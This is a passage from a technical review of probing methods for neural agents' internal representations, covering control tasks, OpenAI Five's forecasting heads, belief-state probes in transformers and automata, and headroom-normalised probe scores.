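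- The other agent stores its column and row as two numbers. A linear head can divide the maze only along a straight line. That is enough to separate west from east but almost never enough for a random colouring, so selectivity is high.

The difference in selectivity reflects the format in which the agents store position, since both represent it perfectly.

### Controls that work for an agent

A better control gives the squares new random names at the start of each episode and keeps them fixed until it ends. Square 7 might be 31 in one episode and 12 in the next, so no single mapping from squares to names fits every episode. The head has to identify the episode from the activations and store its names in its weights. With 1,000 episodes there are 50,000 names, but the linear head for a small maze has only 12,800 weights. For a fact that is constant within an episode, such as the goal's location,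 one random label per episode is enough.

The test must use held-out moments from the training episodes, because the random names in a new episode are unpredictable. If the head scores above chance, it can memorise episodes, so the real readout needs testing on new episodes, since neighbouring moments from the same episode are too similar for a fair test.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers (2026)* describes a related control that preserves how often each label occurs. Its probes separate successful from failed states at different positions in a language model's reasoning. The control shuffles the labels among states at the same position, so a control probe can learn only the success rate at each position. For a maze agent, one could shuffle the square labels across episodes at the same time step. The accuracy of a head trained on these shuffled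 labels would show how well an agent's square can be predicted from the time step alone. This is a more demanding baseline than the uniform guessing used for the maze agents of Mirowski and colleagues.

Testing on held-out mazes shows whether the head has memorised a map. The label must mean the same thing in every maze, as "three squares east of the start" does and "square 17" does not. Training the agent in all the mazes and the head in only some of them isolates what the head has memorised. If the agent has not seen the test mazes either, a low score may only mean that the agent is lost. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* ran a comparable test, training probes on scenes in one drawing style and testing them on scenes in another. The correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the pretrained model, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for a random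 one. Part of each readout depended on the style, but pretraining still helped in the new style.

An untrained agent should receive the same observations and actions as the trained one. If it chose its own actions, it would visit different parts of the maze, which might itself make its position easier or harder to predict. One can record the trained agent's episodes, run them through a network with random weights, and train an identical head on the resulting activations. The penalty for this head needs to be tuned separately, and repeating the process with several random networks would show how much the baseline varies.

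The last control is the test for memory described earlier, in which a head receives only the current observation. If the observations are camera images, this head should be a visual network trained directly on the position labels, because a linear head on raw pixels would be too weak a baseline.

A head reading an untrained recurrent agent's activations may be more accurate than this image-only head, because random recurrent layers retain some scrambled information about recent images. If the trained agent's readout is more accurate than the image-only head but only as accurate as the untrained agent's, its activations carry information from the past, but there is no evidence that the agent learned to keep it.

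## Forecasting heads in the Dota 2 system OpenAI Five

The heads on OpenAI Five predicted which team would win, how rich each hero would end up, and which enemy buildings a hero would help to destroy. OpenAI's researchers used these forecasts to study what the system was planning. The forecasts were often good, but a head can forecast an action without relying on information about a plan, just as a spectator can often tell that a tower is about to fall without knowing the players' plans. Testing whether the heads used such information requires a comparison that the researchers didn't publish.

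### What the heads predicted

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight each other, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the opposing base. Towers guard the way to each base, and both sides have a steady stream of computer-controlled soldiers called creeps. A game takes about 45 minutes. Each team sees only the areas near its own units and buildings.

OpenAI Five ran a copy of the same network for each of its heroes. The network received about 16,000 numbers describing the visible game, 7.5 times a second, and passed them through an LSTM with 4,096 units. Berner and colleagues wanted to know, for example, whether a hero was planning to attack a tower or just doing as much damage as it could in the next few seconds. They added small fully connected networks that read the LSTM's output and predicted

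- whether the team would win;
- where the hero would rank in its team, from 1 to 5, in total resources at the end of the game;
- for each enemy building, whether this hero would help to destroy it in the near future.

All the heads except the win head were behind a stop-gradient, so any information the building-prediction heads used from the LSTM came from the rest of the training.

### Labels when the outcome is still unknown

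The training system cut games into segments of about 30 seconds and learned from each one without waiting for the game to finish. Only the last segment of a game shows who won. For the others, Berner and colleagues used the head's own later prediction as the label. For a segment that runs from time t₁ to t₂, every step gets the label

- y = 1 if the game ends in this segment and the team wins;
- y = 0 if the game ends in this segment and the team loses;
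- y = ŷ(t₂) otherwise, where ŷ(t₂) is the head's predicted win probability at the end of the segment.

The head first learns to predict the result from the final half-minute of the game. Its predictions there then provide useful labels for the half-minute before, and so on back to the start. A 45-minute game has about 90 of these segments. Reinforcement learning commonly uses this method, called bootstrapping, to train estimates of future reward. Berner and colleagues report that bootstrapping gave the heads "a degree of calibration and accuracy".

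Bootstrapping can make a head understate what the representation contains. Suppose the head is already ideal at the end of the segment, so that ŷ(t₂) = P(win | h at t₂). The average label at an earlier time t is then

E[P(win | h at t₂) | h at t]

This equals P(win | h at t) if the later activations keep all the information in the earlier ones that is relevant to the result. If the network loses some of that information in between, the two can differ. Suppose two early states are equally common, and one always leads to a win and the other to a loss, but the LSTM has the same activations in both cases 30 seconds later. The later prediction is 0.5, so the head learns to output 0.5 for both early states, even though a head trained on the final results could distinguish them by their activations. This problem is probably small in Dota 2, because the network receives a fresh description of the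 game at every step.

The building heads also used a discount with a two-minute horizon, because Berner and colleagues wanted to know whether an attack would happen soon. The label for an event T seconds away is approximately e^(−T/120). A tower that the hero helps destroy 30 seconds later has a label of 0.78, which falls to 0.37 if the destruction is two minutes away. An output of 0.37 could therefore mean a certain attack in two minutes or a 37% chance of an immediate one, so Berner and colleagues warn against reading these outputs as calibrated probabilities.

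### The first game of the 2019 finals

In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. Berner and colleagues tracked the heads' outputs through the first game. The predicted chance of winning dropped about five minutes in, when OpenAI Five unexpectedly lost three heroes in quick succession. At about 18 minutes, OpenAI Five killed three human heroes in a row, then gathered in the middle of the map and advanced. The forecast reached 95%, and OpenAI Five won after 38 minutes.

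One correct forecast can't show that the head's 95% forecasts are right 95% of the time. The head learned from games that OpenAI Five played against itself, 80% of them against its latest version and 20% against older ones. Even if its probabilities were accurate for those games, they could be wrong for games against people, who play differently.

When two of OpenAI Five's heroes, Gyrocopter and Crystal Maiden, began attacking a tower at the bottom of the map, the building heads' forecasts that they would help destroy it rose. The forecasts fell back to zero after the human players' heroes chased the pair away. Creeps destroyed the tower half a minute later, but the drop was correct because the heads predicted whether each hero would help destroy the tower, not whether it would fall.

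Berner and colleagues describe the episode as a plan that changed. But a spectator who saw two heroes hitting a tower would also have expected them to destroy it, and would have stopped expecting this when the enemy arrived. The forecasts would be stronger evidence of a plan if they had risen before the heroes visibly prepared for the attack.

### Forecasts that affected the game

OpenAI added the win-probability output in 2018 to see what the system was predicting. The researchers later realised they could also use it to choose heroes, by reading the prediction on the first frame of a game with a given line-up. OpenAI Five could play 17 heroes, which gives 4,900,896 combinations of two teams. Berner and colleagues computed the win probability for all of them in advance. A drafting program then picked the hero that led to the highest win probability, assuming the opponents would reply with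 their best picks.

In the first game of the finals, OpenAI Five's estimated chance of winning rose from 52.8% to 65.1% after the humans' first choice. It rose again after their second and third choices and stayed constant after the last two, which means those two were the best available by the head's estimate.

These estimates are for games between copies of OpenAI Five. For instance, the head gave the hero Earthshaker a low value because the agent had trouble with the geometry of one of the hero's abilities. A skilled human might get much more out of Earthshaker. Choosing the line-up with the highest estimate also tends to favour line-ups whose chances the head overestimates, so the chosen team's true chances are probably somewhat lower than forecast.

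The draft affected the match, so the win head helped choose the team whose victory it later forecast at 95%. The draft did not affect what OpenAI Five learned, because its training games used random heroes. The wealth-rank head, however, did have an influence during training, through the item-buying script described earlier.

### How far ahead the heads could forecast

Three members of the OpenAI Five team studied such forecasts across training. Raiman, Zhang and Wolski (2019), in *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five*, trained decoders with one or more hidden layers on the LSTM's hidden state. Besides the win probability and the wealth rank, the decoders predicted future gold, kills and deaths, the places a hero would reach, and the buildings that either team would destroy. For an event such as a tower's destruction, the label at each step is

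y_t = max(γ · y_{t+1}, x_t)

where x_t is 1 if the event happens on the next step and 0 otherwise. The decay factor γ is 1 − 1/900, which at 7.5 steps a second gives the two-minute horizon. At the end of a segment, the decoder's own prediction stands in for the unknown future, as it does for the win head.

Raiman and colleagues report evidence of planning "30-90s ahead of time", although they write of minutes in their abstract. In the first game against OG, the decoders predicted an attack on the towers in the middle of the map 55 seconds before the team was about to carry it out. In the second game, the decoders predicted an attack on a tower in the enemy base, then stopped predicting it when an enemy hero came to defend the tower.

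The range of 30 to 90 seconds depends partly on how they measured it. They used a threshold to turn each output into a yes or no, and recorded the time of the earliest correct yes. With a threshold of 0.5, an ideal decoder would output yes for a completely certain event only in the last 83 seconds before it, because the event's discounted label is below 0.5 until then. A lower threshold or a slower decay would give longer lead times for the same agent. They chose the threshold on 4,000 separate games but don't state its value.

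They also used 1,000 games of self-play to compare decoders from different points in training. Decoders from later in training forecast events earlier, which suggests that the agent's representation had come to hold more information about those events. However, if the decoders trained alongside the agent, as the labelling method was designed to allow, the later ones had also been trained for longer.

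Forecasts of the team's own attacks peaked at about version 10,000 of the agent, while forecasts of the enemy's attacks kept improving until the final version, 56,000. The agent was still getting much better at the game after version 10,000. Berner and colleagues describe a run trained from scratch, apparently the same one, whose skill rating rose from 210 at version 15,000 to 258 at version 54,000. The early peak doesn't rule out that the decoders were measuring how well the agent planned its attacks. One might expect better planning to improve those forecasts, but better opponents also make attacks harder to predict.

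### Forecast or plan?

A plan here is information about later actions that the agent has computed and that influences what it does now, whereas a forecast only has to be right. Some outputs of Raiman and colleagues' decoders are clearly forecasts of things the agent did not plan. The decoders predicted the destruction of the agent's own buildings and the deaths of its own heroes from the same hidden state as its supposed plans.

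The LSTM also needed to represent something about which towers were likely to fall in order to support good estimates of future reward, whether or not it planned attacks. A linear layer on the LSTM produced these estimates. The team earned reward for destroying enemy towers, including 2.25 points for an outer tower, compared with 5 for winning the game. Two thirds of a tower's reward came gradually as it lost health.

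The win forecasts seem to reflect the state of the game more than one agent's intentions. Berner and colleagues replayed the first game against OG through the agent they had trained from scratch. As its training went on, its forecasts converged to those of the original agent, even though it had learned from different games and chose none of the moves in the replay. A simpler explanation than shared habits of play, which two agents of the same design could have, is that both heads had learned to estimate the chance of winning from the visible state of the game.

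Other researchers have forecast events in Dota 2 without access to any player's internal state. *Win Prediction in Esports* (2017) predicted the winners of professional games from the current state of play. In *Time to Die* (2019), Katona, Spick and colleagues trained a network on recorded games, using 287 features for each hero, to predict which heroes would die within five seconds. It predicted 72.5% of deaths, and 37.7% of its death predictions were correct, although only about 1% of the data preceded a death. Precision fell sharply when they lengthened the window towards 20 seconds.

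Yang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Events in MOBA Games*, used over 50,000 matches of a similar game, *Honor of Kings*, to predict the winner, the next hero to kill or be killed, and the team that would defeat a boss monster. They mention that their data could also supply labels for tower destruction, but they did not test this. So none of these models shows how well a spectator could forecast an attack on a tower a minute ahead. Predictions of deaths lose precision rapidly at longer range, which is a reason to take a good forecast a minute ahead seriously, although a death in a skirmish is probably harder to foresee than an attack by a whole team.

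Neither Berner and colleagues nor Raiman and colleagues report a comparison with a head that receives only the game state that OpenAI Five observed. This state includes the positions of visible heroes and creeps, the direction they face, and the health of each visible building over the last 16 steps. The comparison head should have its own recurrent network, since the LSTM also receives earlier observations, and it should train on the same labels. If it forecast attacks as well as the heads on the LSTM did, their accuracy would not be evidence that they had detected a plan.

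A later paper, *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024), made this comparison in Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. It trained one predictor on the current state and action, and another that also received the agent's internal computations. An action prediction counted as correct only if all of the next five actions were right. The paper also tested predictions of whether the agent would step on a randomly chosen empty square within five steps.

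MuZero searches through possible futures before each move, and access to that search raised the accuracy of action predictions from 40% to 87%. Two other agents, DRC and IMPALA, had no explicit search. Earlier work had reported that DRC, a recurrent network, learned to plan, while Chung and colleagues classed IMPALA as non-planning. Reading either agent's activations moderately improved action predictions but did not improve predictions about the square.

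According to Chung and colleagues, even the moderate gain could arise either because the activations contain a plan or because they describe the current state in a form that is easier to learn from. The gain for IMPALA makes the second explanation plausible. Beating an input-only head would therefore be necessary but not sufficient to support the claim about OpenAI Five.

A closer test would compare moments when the observations were nearly the same but the building forecasts differed. If the heroes then attacked the predicted towers, the LSTM would hold information about their coming actions that the observations did not supply. Showing that this information guided the heroes would still require changing it and checking whether they attacked a different tower. Researchers later ran this kind of test with plan probes in Sokoban.

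### Heads that change what they read

Without a stop-gradient, a readout may reflect something the agent learned from the head's training. The heads in *SkyNet*, the 2026 card-game agent mentioned earlier, have no stop-gradient. They predict each player's chance of winning and final rank in Skyjo, a game in which each player has a grid of 12 cards, most of them face down at first, and tries to finish with the lowest total.

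The paper compares the agent with a version that lacks these heads. The agent with the heads won 36.0% of games after 125 rounds of training and 75.3% after 1,000. This agent also has an added layer that marks whose point of view the network should take. No agent was trained with the heads alone, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from them.

The probes for hidden cards have the same problem. The positive scores came from the representation after the added layer, with an R² of 0.076 for the player's own face-down total and 0.168 for the opponent's. The representation just before that layer also received the heads' gradient, but its scores were not positive, so the gradient alone was evidently not enough to make the totals linearly decodable there.

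A positive score also doesn't show that the agent had inferred anything about particular hidden cards. The average card in the deck is worth about 5.07 points, so a player can estimate a face-down total from the number of face-down cards, which is visible. If that number were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, this estimate would have an R² of about 0.74. The real distribution will differ, but a baseline that counted cards might well beat both published scores. The probes' poor results are odd, because the same representation predicted the number of face-down cards with an R² of 0.845.

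Simmons-Edler and colleagues provide clearer evidence that a head can create what a later probe finds. Linear decoders recovered position only from foraging agents that had been trained with the position loss. The researchers tried several weights for this loss and chose 0.025 to balance the agent's performance against how well it encoded position, so they tuned the agent partly to make the readout work.

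Simmons-Edler and colleagues also treat the decoding of positions 50 to 100 steps ahead as evidence that the agents can plan. But the decoders could recover positions equally far in the past, which suggests a simpler explanation. If an agent's activations represent its current position, a decoder can use them to estimate where the agent was recently and where it will be soon, particularly if the agent spends about a quarter of its time asleep, as these agents did. A better baseline would be a decoder given the agent's true position and direction of movement. Comparing the two would show whether the activations improve the forecast.

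## Small tasks where the correct belief can be calculated

A poor readout from a maze agent may mean that the agent forgot something or that its observations were never enough to determine the answer. In a small enough world, researchers can tell which by calculating the correct belief at every step. They have compared these exact beliefs with the activations of agents trained on reward and of transformers trained to predict the next symbol. They have also tested whether agents trained on reward learn the state of their world, using tasks in which an agent with perfect memory would have no uncertainty.

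### Measuring information about the exact belief

Lambrechts trained recurrent networks to estimate future reward, and chose tasks where the correct belief can be calculated or closely approximated. A recurrent network could in principle compute this belief. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* points out that each new belief is a fixed function of the old belief and the latest observation, and that a recurrent network updates its state in the same way. But training on reward may lead the network to a different representation that predicts reward just as well.

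The simplest task is the T-Maze, a corridor that takes 50 steps to cross and ends in a junction. The treasure is either up or down from the junction, and a sign at the start shows which. The corridor squares all look alike. The two possible layouts have 51 squares each, which makes 102 states. An agent that remembers the sign and keeps track of its moves can always determine which state it is in. In a noisier version, each move has a 30% chance of going in a random direction.

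In the Mountain Hike, the agent crosses continuous terrain and receives only a noisy reading of its altitude. The exact belief is intractable, so Lambrechts approximated it with a particle filter, which represents the belief as a set of sample states. After each action, the filter moves every sample, weights it by how well it fits the new altitude reading, and draws a new set from these samples with probability proportional to their weights.

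To estimate the mutual information between the hidden state h and the belief b, Lambrechts trained a separate network F to distinguish matched pairs from shuffled ones. A matched pair takes both from the same moment, and a shuffled pair takes them from different moments. For any F,

I(h; b) ≥ E_matched[F(h, b)] − ln E_shuffled[e^F(h, b)]

Training adjusts F to make the right-hand side as large as possible. Suppose there are n equally common beliefs and each has its own hidden state. The best F outputs ln n for matching pairs and a very large negative number for the rest. A shuffled pair matches by chance one time in n, so the second average is (1/n) · n = 1 and its logarithm is zero. The bound then equals ln n, the full mutual information between belief and hidden state.

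In the 50-step T-Maze, an optimal agent visits all 102 states equally often, so the information cannot exceed log₂ 102 = 6.67 bits. The best networks reached about 6.5 bits. The estimated information rose with the agent's total reward across five kinds of recurrent network and all stages of training, with a linear correlation of 0.82. In the other tasks, which included a longer T-Maze and a Mountain Hike with a hidden starting direction, the correlation was between 0.53 and 0.60.

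Some correlation would arise anyway, because both quantities grow during training. The information also depends on the agent's route. An agent that never got past the first four squares of either corridor would visit only eight states, so the information could not exceed 3 bits however good its memory was. Lambrechts therefore repeated the measurement for one kind of network, the GRU, on histories from noisier policies, including a fully random one. The information was lower when the policy was noisier, but it still rose during training even with the random policy, whose routes don't change as the network learns, so better routes can't fully explain the increase.

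An optimal policy in the noiseless T-Mazes can walk right until it reaches the junction and then turn the way the sign indicated. A representation that held only the sign and the current observation would carry about 1.3 bits about the belief. Lambrechts infers that an optimal policy requires a minimum amount of information from the fact that no network with less than 5 bits reached the maximum reward, but an optimal policy needs much less than 5 bits.

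The networks probably held more information because they were estimating values. The treasure's discounted value is 4 at the junction but 4 × 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 1.46 at the start, so estimating it accurately requires the agent's position, even though the position hardly matters for choosing an action.

Lambrechts also added up to four variables that drifted at random and had no effect on reward, and gave the agent a noisy reading of each. Information about irrelevant variables generally fell during training while information about relevant ones rose, and both trends continued long after the GRU had found the optimal policy. With four irrelevant variables, the GRU still carried more information about them than about the maze, because there was much more to know about them. The amount of information an agent carries about a fact is therefore a poor guide to how much the fact matters to it. Whether that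 amount rises or falls during training is a better guide.

A high mutual information estimate doesn't mean that a readout head could easily extract the belief. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Belief states of POMDPs and internal states of recurrent RL agents*, note that smooth, invertible changes to either variable leave mutual information unchanged. In practice, the estimate partly depends on how the belief is encoded, because F has only two hidden layers and learns from 10,000 samples. A rising estimate may therefore mean that the belief has become easier to extract, rather than that the network remembers more.

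### The posterior as a target

A readout head normally learns to predict the true state, because a simulator supplies it. If the correct belief (the posterior) is known, a probe can learn to predict that instead. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) did this for small transformers trained to predict the next symbol in a sequence.

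The two targets are closely related. Let s be the true state, written as a vector with a 1 for that state and 0 for all others. Let b be the posterior and a the activations, which the network computes from the history. For any linear probe Wa + c,

E‖s − (Wa + c)‖² = E‖s − b‖² + E‖b − (Wa + c)‖²

The cross term vanishes because b is the average of s given the history, and the history determines a. No probe can reduce E‖s − b‖², which is the uncertainty that remains even with a perfect memory. With unlimited data, both targets therefore lead to the same probe, but only the posterior target can give an error of zero, and any error against that target comes from the representation or the limits of the probe.

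This resolves the ambiguity in the earlier two-hallway example, where a stored bit was right 80% of the time. A probe trained on the true state has a squared error of 0.16 for the probability of "left", whether the sign was unreliable or the agent misremembered a reliable one. If the sign was unreliable, the posterior is 0.8 or 0.2, and a probe trained on the posterior can match it exactly. If the sign was reliable, the posterior is 1 or 0, and a probe trained on it still has an error of 0.16.

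The sequences came from hidden Markov processes, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. One of them, Mess3, has three states and three symbols, one for each state. At each step, it stays in its state with probability 0.9 or moves to either of the others with probability 0.05 each. It then emits the new state's symbol with probability 0.85 and each of the other symbols with probability 0.075. The belief update is the same as for an agent, but without actions.

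An observer who starts with no information and sees an A should give the three states probabilities of 0.85, 0.075 and 0.075. If the next letter is B, the probabilities become about 0.36, 0.59 and 0.05. If it is another A, they become about 0.97, 0.01 and 0.01. The beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal when plotted inside a triangle with one corner for each state.

Shai and colleagues fitted a linear map from the transformer's 64 activations at the last layer to these probabilities. The predicted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004. The pattern emerged gradually during training, so the architecture alone did not produce it. A map fitted on 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. A map fitted after shuffling the beliefs among the sequences sent every point to the middle of the triangle. Like random labels in a control task,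 this test shows that the probe could not have produced the fractal by itself.

These controls don't show how far back the network's memory reached. With Mess3, the last few letters determine much of the belief, and Shai and colleagues didn't test a probe that received only those letters. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, that baseline matched the trained transformer.

A second process gives better evidence that the network represented more than it needed for its next output. The process emits bits in groups of three. The first two are random, and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they are the same. If an observer knows where a group begins, the first bit doesn't help them predict the second, but they need both to predict the third. A network that forgot the first bit immediately would therefore predict the second bit just as well but the third bit worse.

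There are 36 distinct beliefs for this process, many of which imply the same prediction for the next symbol. Shai and colleagues decoded these beliefs from the transformer and measured the distance between every pair. The distances between the correct beliefs accounted for the decoded distances with an R² of 0.95, compared with 0.31 for the distances between the next-symbol predictions.

However, the probe needed the activations from all the layers at once. It did poorly on any single layer, including the last, which only has to support the next prediction.

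A linear readout can also fail on a network that predicts well. Shai and colleagues cite a transformer that a researcher built by hand, which predicts this process perfectly but does not represent the beliefs linearly. They also say that they did not test whether the trained transformers used the decoded beliefs to compute new ones.

### Agents that steer a hidden machine

Training a network to predict the next symbol rewards it at every step for tracking the state of its world. Allchin (2026), in *When Does Reward Teach State?*, asked whether a weaker signal, a reward at the end of an episode, is enough to teach a network to do this. The world is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states and a table that gives the next state for each symbol. At each step the agent chooses the symbol with probability c, usually 0.5, and otherwise the environment draws one at random. The agent observes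 every symbol, which steps it controls and how many steps remain, but never the state. It earns a reward of 1 if the machine finishes in an accepting state and 0 otherwise.

In the parity task, for example, the state is whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd, and the agent wins if the final number is even. The observed symbols fully determine the state, so the correct belief always puts all its probability on the true state, and the posterior and the true state are the same target. As Allchin says, the task tests computing and remembering a known function of the history, not weighing uncertain evidence.

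Because the automaton is known, the best possible chance of success can be computed backwards from the end. With q for the state, r for the number of steps left and δ(q, a) for the state that follows when symbol a occurs,

V(q, 0) = 1 if q is accepting, and 0 otherwise

V(q, r) = c · maxₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1) + (1 − c) · averageₐ V(δ(q, a), r − 1)

For parity with c = 0.5, an agent that controls the last symbol can always win, and otherwise it wins half the time. The value with one step left is therefore 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.75 from either state, and it stays at 0.75 with more steps left. Random play wins half the time, which is 0.67 of the best possible rate. Allchin reports all rewards as fractions of the best possible reward.

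A linear probe predicts the state from the agent's activations, and its score is

recovery = (acc − maj) / (1 − maj)

where acc is the probe's accuracy and maj is the accuracy of always naming the most common state. If the most common state occurs 60% of the time and the probe is right 80% of the time, recovery is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

A low score could also mean that the network is too small to track the state. To rule this out, Allchin trained the same kind of network, a GRU, directly on the state labels. These networks identified the state perfectly, even in sequences four times as long as those in training. So when an agent with this network fails the probe, the cause is what it learned from reward.

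The learning algorithm made a large difference. With A2C, a relatively weak algorithm, parity agents earned 0.66, no better than random play, and the probe beat always guessing the most common state by one percentage point. With PPO, a stronger algorithm, they earned 0.79 and the probe's lead was 13 points. Training A2C for five times as long raised reward on a three-state counter from 0.51 to 0.95 and the probe's lead from 2 to 34 points, but it changed almost nothing on parity.

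### Which machines the agents failed to learn

Allchin found a warning sign that is visible in an automaton's transition table before training. The sign is that no symbol sends two different states to the same next state, which makes the automaton a permutation automaton. Parity is an example, since a 1 swaps even and odd and a 0 leaves them unchanged. Early symbols therefore affect the state forever, and the agent has to keep a running count. But if the state is just the last symbol, each new symbol erases the effect of the earlier ones.

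Allchin generated 153 new automata with three to seven states and trained five PPO agents on each. An automaton counted as failing the state probe if its average recovery was below 0.5.

| Type of automaton | Number | Failed the state probe | Passed, but reward below 0.85 | Passed, with reward of at least 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 103 | 86 | 8 | 9 |
| Other | 50 | 20 | 13 | 17 |

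The absence of the warning doesn't guarantee success, because 20 of the 50 other automata failed too. The failures don't seem to depend on using a linear probe, since 103 of the 106 remained when Allchin used a probe with a hidden layer. Allchin also checked whether the probe was testing distinctions that didn't matter to the reward. Merging states that had the same value and the same best actions at every remaining number of steps didn't change any automaton's category.

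A likely cause is that random symbols hide the effect of early actions. In parity, a single random symbol makes even and odd equally likely, so the agent's earlier actions don't affect the expected reward. Allchin proves a bound on the learning signal for an early action, assuming that the agent's later actions don't depend on that action or on the symbols that follow it. For parity, the bound shrinks in proportion to cˢ, where s is the number of later steps. With c = 0.5 and ten later steps, cˢ is about a thousandth. Allchin offers this as a candidate mechanism, since the bound need not hold for an agent that has learned to react to later symbols.

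Allchin made the observations of a five-state counter more informative by adding a symbol at every step that identified the state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. Average reward rose from 0.50 to 0.90, and the probe's lead over always guessing the most common state rose from 17 to 38 percentage points. Also training the agent to predict the added symbol increased the lead to 47 points. This fits the results of Guo and colleagues, whose networks kept information about an object's position when it affected what they had to predict.

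### Reward without the state, and the state without reward

In 21 of the 153 automata, the probe recovered the state but the agent earned a reward below 0.85. In one hand-designed task, where the agent had to make a sequence end in 1000, the probe's lead was 62 points but the agent's reward was only 0.41. High reward without a decodable state was much rarer. Of the 106 automata where the probe failed to recover the state, only two had a reward of 0.85 or more, and the median reward across the 106 was 0.48.

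Poor reward alone isn't enough to tell which kind of failure has occurred. Allchin extracted a 20-state automaton from the rule that checks the digits of a product barcode. Agents did badly on both this task and the task of ending in 1000, but the probe's lead was only 3 points on the barcode task. The barcode agents lacked a decodable state, while the agents on the other task had one but acted poorly.

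An agent may not use a state that a probe can decode from its activations. To test this, Allchin shifted the activations along the probe's direction for a different state and checked whether the agent's preferred action changed to the one the automaton's table predicted. The baseline was a shift of the same size in a random direction.

In seven policies that had learned the state from an extra prediction loss, the edit produced the predicted action in 32% to 68% of cases, compared with 0% to 21% for random edits. In five agents trained on reward alone to make a sequence end in 101, the edit worked in 4% to 47% of cases, compared with 4% to 7% for random edits, and in two of the five it did no better than random edits. The state was decodable in this task, so decoding alone would not have shown which agents' actions responded to it.

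A small trial with the language model Qwen2.5-3B shows that the state can also be decodable before any training on the task. For a seven-state counter over eight steps, a linear probe on the original model reached 87% balanced accuracy, where chance is 14%, although the model's reward was only 0.21. In one training run, the reward later collapsed to 0.06 while the probe still scored 78%. Probe results for a pretrained model should therefore be compared with those from the same model before training, because a comparison with chance would make the training look far more successful than it was.

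### How an agent's own route flatters a probe

Researchers usually collect a probe's data while the agent acts, so the agent's behavior determines which states the probe has to tell apart. Suppose an agent keeps a five-state machine in state 1 for 50% of the time, in state 2 for 40%, and in the other three states for a combined 10%. The agent's activations distinguish states 1 and 2 but always confuse each of the others with one of those two. A probe is then right 90% of the time. Always guessing state 1 would be right 50% of the time, so recovery is (0.9 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.8.

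If the same network instead receives histories in which all five states are equally common, the probe can identify only states 1 and 2. Its accuracy is 40%, compared with 20% for always naming one state, and recovery is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The test now includes distinctions the network never learned, so subtracting the accuracy for the most common state doesn't fully correct for a narrow route.

A very narrow route also makes the score unstable. If the agent spends 95% of its time in one state, the denominator 1 − maj is 0.05, so a change of one percentage point in the probe's accuracy changes recovery by 0.2.

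Allchin checked for this effect by running the trained networks on random symbols and fitting new probes. The number of failures rose from 106 to 112, because ten automata that had passed on the agent's own histories now failed and four that had failed now passed. For the five-state counter, average recovery fell from 0.48 to 0.26. The agents had visited at least 93% of the states on average, so the problem was mainly that they visited some states more often than others.

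Random histories may contain situations that the agent never met in training, so a low score on them could reflect unfamiliar input rather than a failure to track the state where the agent normally acts. The agent's own histories are the right test of what information it has while acting, and random ones are a better test of whether it has learned the whole machine. The two kinds of history should be similar in Allchin's tasks, where half the symbols are random, but they could be very different for a skilled maze agent that never enters a dead end. Mirowski and colleagues measured their position decoders on the agents' own routes, so those scores may be somewhat inflated.

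### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even when the route stays the same, the data may become easier or harder to learn from. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes placing each probe score between two reference points. Let T be the fact to predict, O a declared set of simple inputs and I everything the network has received. Then

floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

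The floor is the best R² that any predictor could reach from the simple inputs, and the ceiling is the best it could reach from all of them. The gap between them is the headroom. A probe with score R² recovers a share of it equal to

(R² − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg tests this on transformers that combine the results of several studies into one estimate, as in a medical meta-analysis. The reported effects differ because each study has sampling error, with variance σᵢ², and because the true effect varies from study to study, with variance τ². The transformer receives σᵢ² but not τ². The best estimate weights each study by 1/(σᵢ² + τ²), so the transformer has to infer τ² from the spread of the reported effects.

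The probe predicts the logarithm of the total weight. The simple inputs are the sampling variances, and the full inputs add the reported effects. Garg then changed the data so that sampling error, rather than real differences between studies, caused most of the variation.

| | Original data | Changed data |
|---|---|---|
| Probe R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
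| Share of headroom recovered | 0.78 | 0.82 |

On the original data, the share is (0.64 − 0.01)/(0.82 − 0.01) = 0.78. On the changed data, it is (0.40 − 0.09)/(0.47 − 0.09) = 0.82. The transformer therefore captured about as much of what was available as before. Its raw score fell by more than a third, but the score a perfect reader could reach also fell, from 0.82 to 0.47, so the drop doesn't show that the representation broke down.

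The error in the transformer's own estimates became 12 to 15 times as large. Part of the increase was unavoidable because the changed data were noisier. The transformer's error was within 3% of the error of an ideal estimator that knew τ² on the original data, but 2.1 to 2.6 times the ideal estimator's error on the changed data. Some of this gap arises because the changed data contain less information about τ². The transformer may also have made worse use of the information it still represented, which a probe score can't measure.

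Headroom can disappear in two ways, according to Garg. If the target stops depending on the hidden quantity, the simple inputs suffice and the floor rises towards the ceiling. If the evidence stops revealing the hidden quantity, the ceiling falls towards the floor. Most of the loss in the meta-analysis came from the ceiling, which fell by 0.35 while the floor rose by 0.08.

Probes with very different raw scores can also recover similar shares of the headroom. Garg probed scGPT, a model of gene activity in single cells, for a quantity that depends partly on how thoroughly each cell was sequenced. In one dataset the probe scored 0.81 against a floor of 0.60, recovering 57% of the headroom. In another it scored 0.57 against a floor of 0.13, recovering 52%. Garg also recalculated several published results for language models and for a network trained on the board game Othello.

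Allchin's recovery score has the same form, with the accuracy of always guessing the most common state as the floor and 1 as the ceiling. The ceiling is correct because the observed symbols determine the state, but the floor is too low for some automata. If the state is the last symbol, a head that received only that symbol would be right every time, so a recovery of 1 is no evidence of memory. Other automata in which new symbols erase the effect of earlier ones may have the same problem to a lesser degree. For these, the accuracy of a head given only the last few symbols would be a better floor.

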